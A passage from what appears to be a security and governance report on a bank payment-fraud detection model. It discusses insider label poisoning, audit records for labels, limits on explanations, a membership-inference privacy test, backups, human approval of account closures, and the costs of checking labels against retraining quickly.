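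| Tampering before release | Intruder or employee in the development environment | Altered weights, features or threshold | Signed versions, approval by two people | Try to release an unsigned version | Two colluding employees |
| Monitoring someone's spending | Reviewer with access to the screen | Invasion of privacy | Show only assigned cases, log every search | Search for an unassigned person's payments | Misuse of assigned cases |

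Several remaining risks involve two people colluding. The company cannot remove these risks entirely, but it can choose pairs who are unlikely to collude. A second approval from a colleague at the next desk gives less protection than one from an investigator at the company.

### Decisions to settle before deployment

**Who may supply labels.** The company could require an outside investigator's approval before any bank employee changes more than 10% of the fraud labels for one kind of payment. In the gift-card example, the dishonest employee could then change only 60 labels without approval, instead of 500. The apparent fraud rate would fall from 30% to 27%, and the model would still block the payments. The limit depends on how the company groups payments, so an attacker who knows the groups could spread false labels across several of them.

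The company also has to decide how to label payments that the model blocked. Because these payments never went through, nobody can dispute them. If the company automatically labels them "fraud", the model learns from its own guesses, including the wrong ones. The company should apply that label only after the cardholder or an investigator confirms the fraud.

ETSI recommends recording the supplier's contact details and documentation for purchased training data. A similar record for labels would include the bank, the employee's account, the time and every later change. Without this record, the company could not find the other labels that a dishonest employee had entered or changed.

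Banks need a decision, and reviewers need to know why the model flagged a payment. ETSI recommends giving reviewers explanations that show which features mattered most, to help them intervene when the model is wrong. A thief could use the same explanations to work out what to change to avoid being flagged. The company should therefore return only "approve", "check" or "decline" to the banks' payment systems and show explanations to named reviewers on a separate screen. *Chameleon* suggests that this is not a complete defence.

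To test privacy, the company could train 40 test models. For each one, it would choose 50 legitimate payments, include 25 in the training data and leave out the other 25, then add 16 copies of each of the 50, falsely labelled as fraud. These 800 copies would make up 4% of the model's fraud class. Using many more payments would distort the model, and the test would no longer represent normal conditions.

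Together, the 40 models provide 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The tester sets the attack's score threshold so that it wrongly flags 10 non-members as members, a false-positive rate of 1%. The company might refuse to release the model if the attack correctly flags more than 30 members. At exactly that limit, a flag would raise an attacker's suspicion that a payment was in the training data from 1% to about 3%, or from 50% to 75%. The company may want a stricter limit for payments to clinics. It should also run the test without the false copies, since not every attacker can add data.

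Testing at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1% would take about ten times as many models.

ETSI recommends backing up the latest clean dataset and model, but it is hard to tell which version is clean. If the dishonest employee spread her 500 changes over three months, last week's backup contains nearly all of them. The company could keep a year of weekly versions and the log of label changes, so that it can remove one person's changes and retrain.

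An old model will miss recent kinds of fraud, so ETSI also recommends manual procedures to keep the service running until the company has restored a tested version. The company should practise the whole process before launch, because a backup that takes nine days to restore may be of little use to a bank that needs decisions every second.

**Limits on automatic action.** ETSI tells the company to consider what happens when other systems act on the model's output. Wrongly closing an account can leave someone unable to buy food, whereas wrongly declining a payment is a nuisance. The company could let the model decline single payments but require a person to approve closing an account or blocking a shop. If the model suddenly declined a quarter of a shop's payments, as it might after 500 false disputes, a reviewer would examine the labels before the shop lost most of its business.

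If the 40,000 flagged payments are spread evenly over a year, reviewers would see about 110 a day. At five minutes each, that is roughly nine hours of work, which two reviewers could manage. ETSI also recommends testing whether reviewers can tell real fraud from false alarms. This matters for the model as well as for customers, because the reviewers' decisions become training labels.

ETSI's examples of events that reopen the analysis include new input features and updated tables of risky locations. A change in money-laundering law could also redefine which transactions are suspicious, and in ETSI's example the company then re-evaluates the model. The company should add events that change who has access to what: a new bank, a new source of labels, more detailed scores for an existing client, or more frequent retraining. A sharp fall in detected fraud of any one kind should also reopen the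 analysis.

### Safer labels or faster retraining

Checking labels takes time, during which the model cannot learn from them. *Evaluating XGBoost for Balanced and Imbalanced Data* (2023), a study of fraud detection in telecommunications, points out that some kinds of fraud may not appear in the training data and that companies may take a long time to identify them. Checking labels would add to that delay and increase the losses.

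Suppose a new kind of fraud costs €6,000 a day. The company can release a retrained model four days after confirming the first cases, or hold new labels for 14 days of checks and release the model after 18 days. It can also have an analyst write a temporary rule that stops 80% of the fraud from the third day.

| | New model after 4 days | New model after 18 days | Cost of the longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
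| Retraining only | €24,000 | €108,000 | €84,000 |
| With a temporary rule | €14,400 | €31,200 | €16,800 |

With four new kinds of fraud a year, the longer wait costs €336,000 a year without temporary rules and €67,200 with them. If a successful poisoning attack lets through 100 payments a day of €150 each for 20 days, the loss is €300,000. To pay for themselves, the checks would have to prevent more than one such attack a year without temporary rules, but only about one every four and a half years with them.

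The company therefore has a good reason to write the temporary rules, but a weaker reason to hold labels if nobody is available to write those rules. It could also hold only the riskiest labels, such as reversed disputes and sudden clusters from one bank, and use the rest immediately. The calculation leaves out privacy, which is harder to quantify, and nobody has reliable figures for how often such attacks happen.

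ETSI's guidance on updates adds a further delay. System Operators have to tell users before they update a model, and ETSI's example is at least a month's notice, with at least a month to test the new version. If the company applied this to every weekly retraining, a new kind of fraud could cost €180,000 in the first 30 days unless the company added a temporary rule. The month is only an example, so the company could agree a weekly schedule with the banks in advance and keep the longer notice for a new base model, new features or a different blocking threshold.
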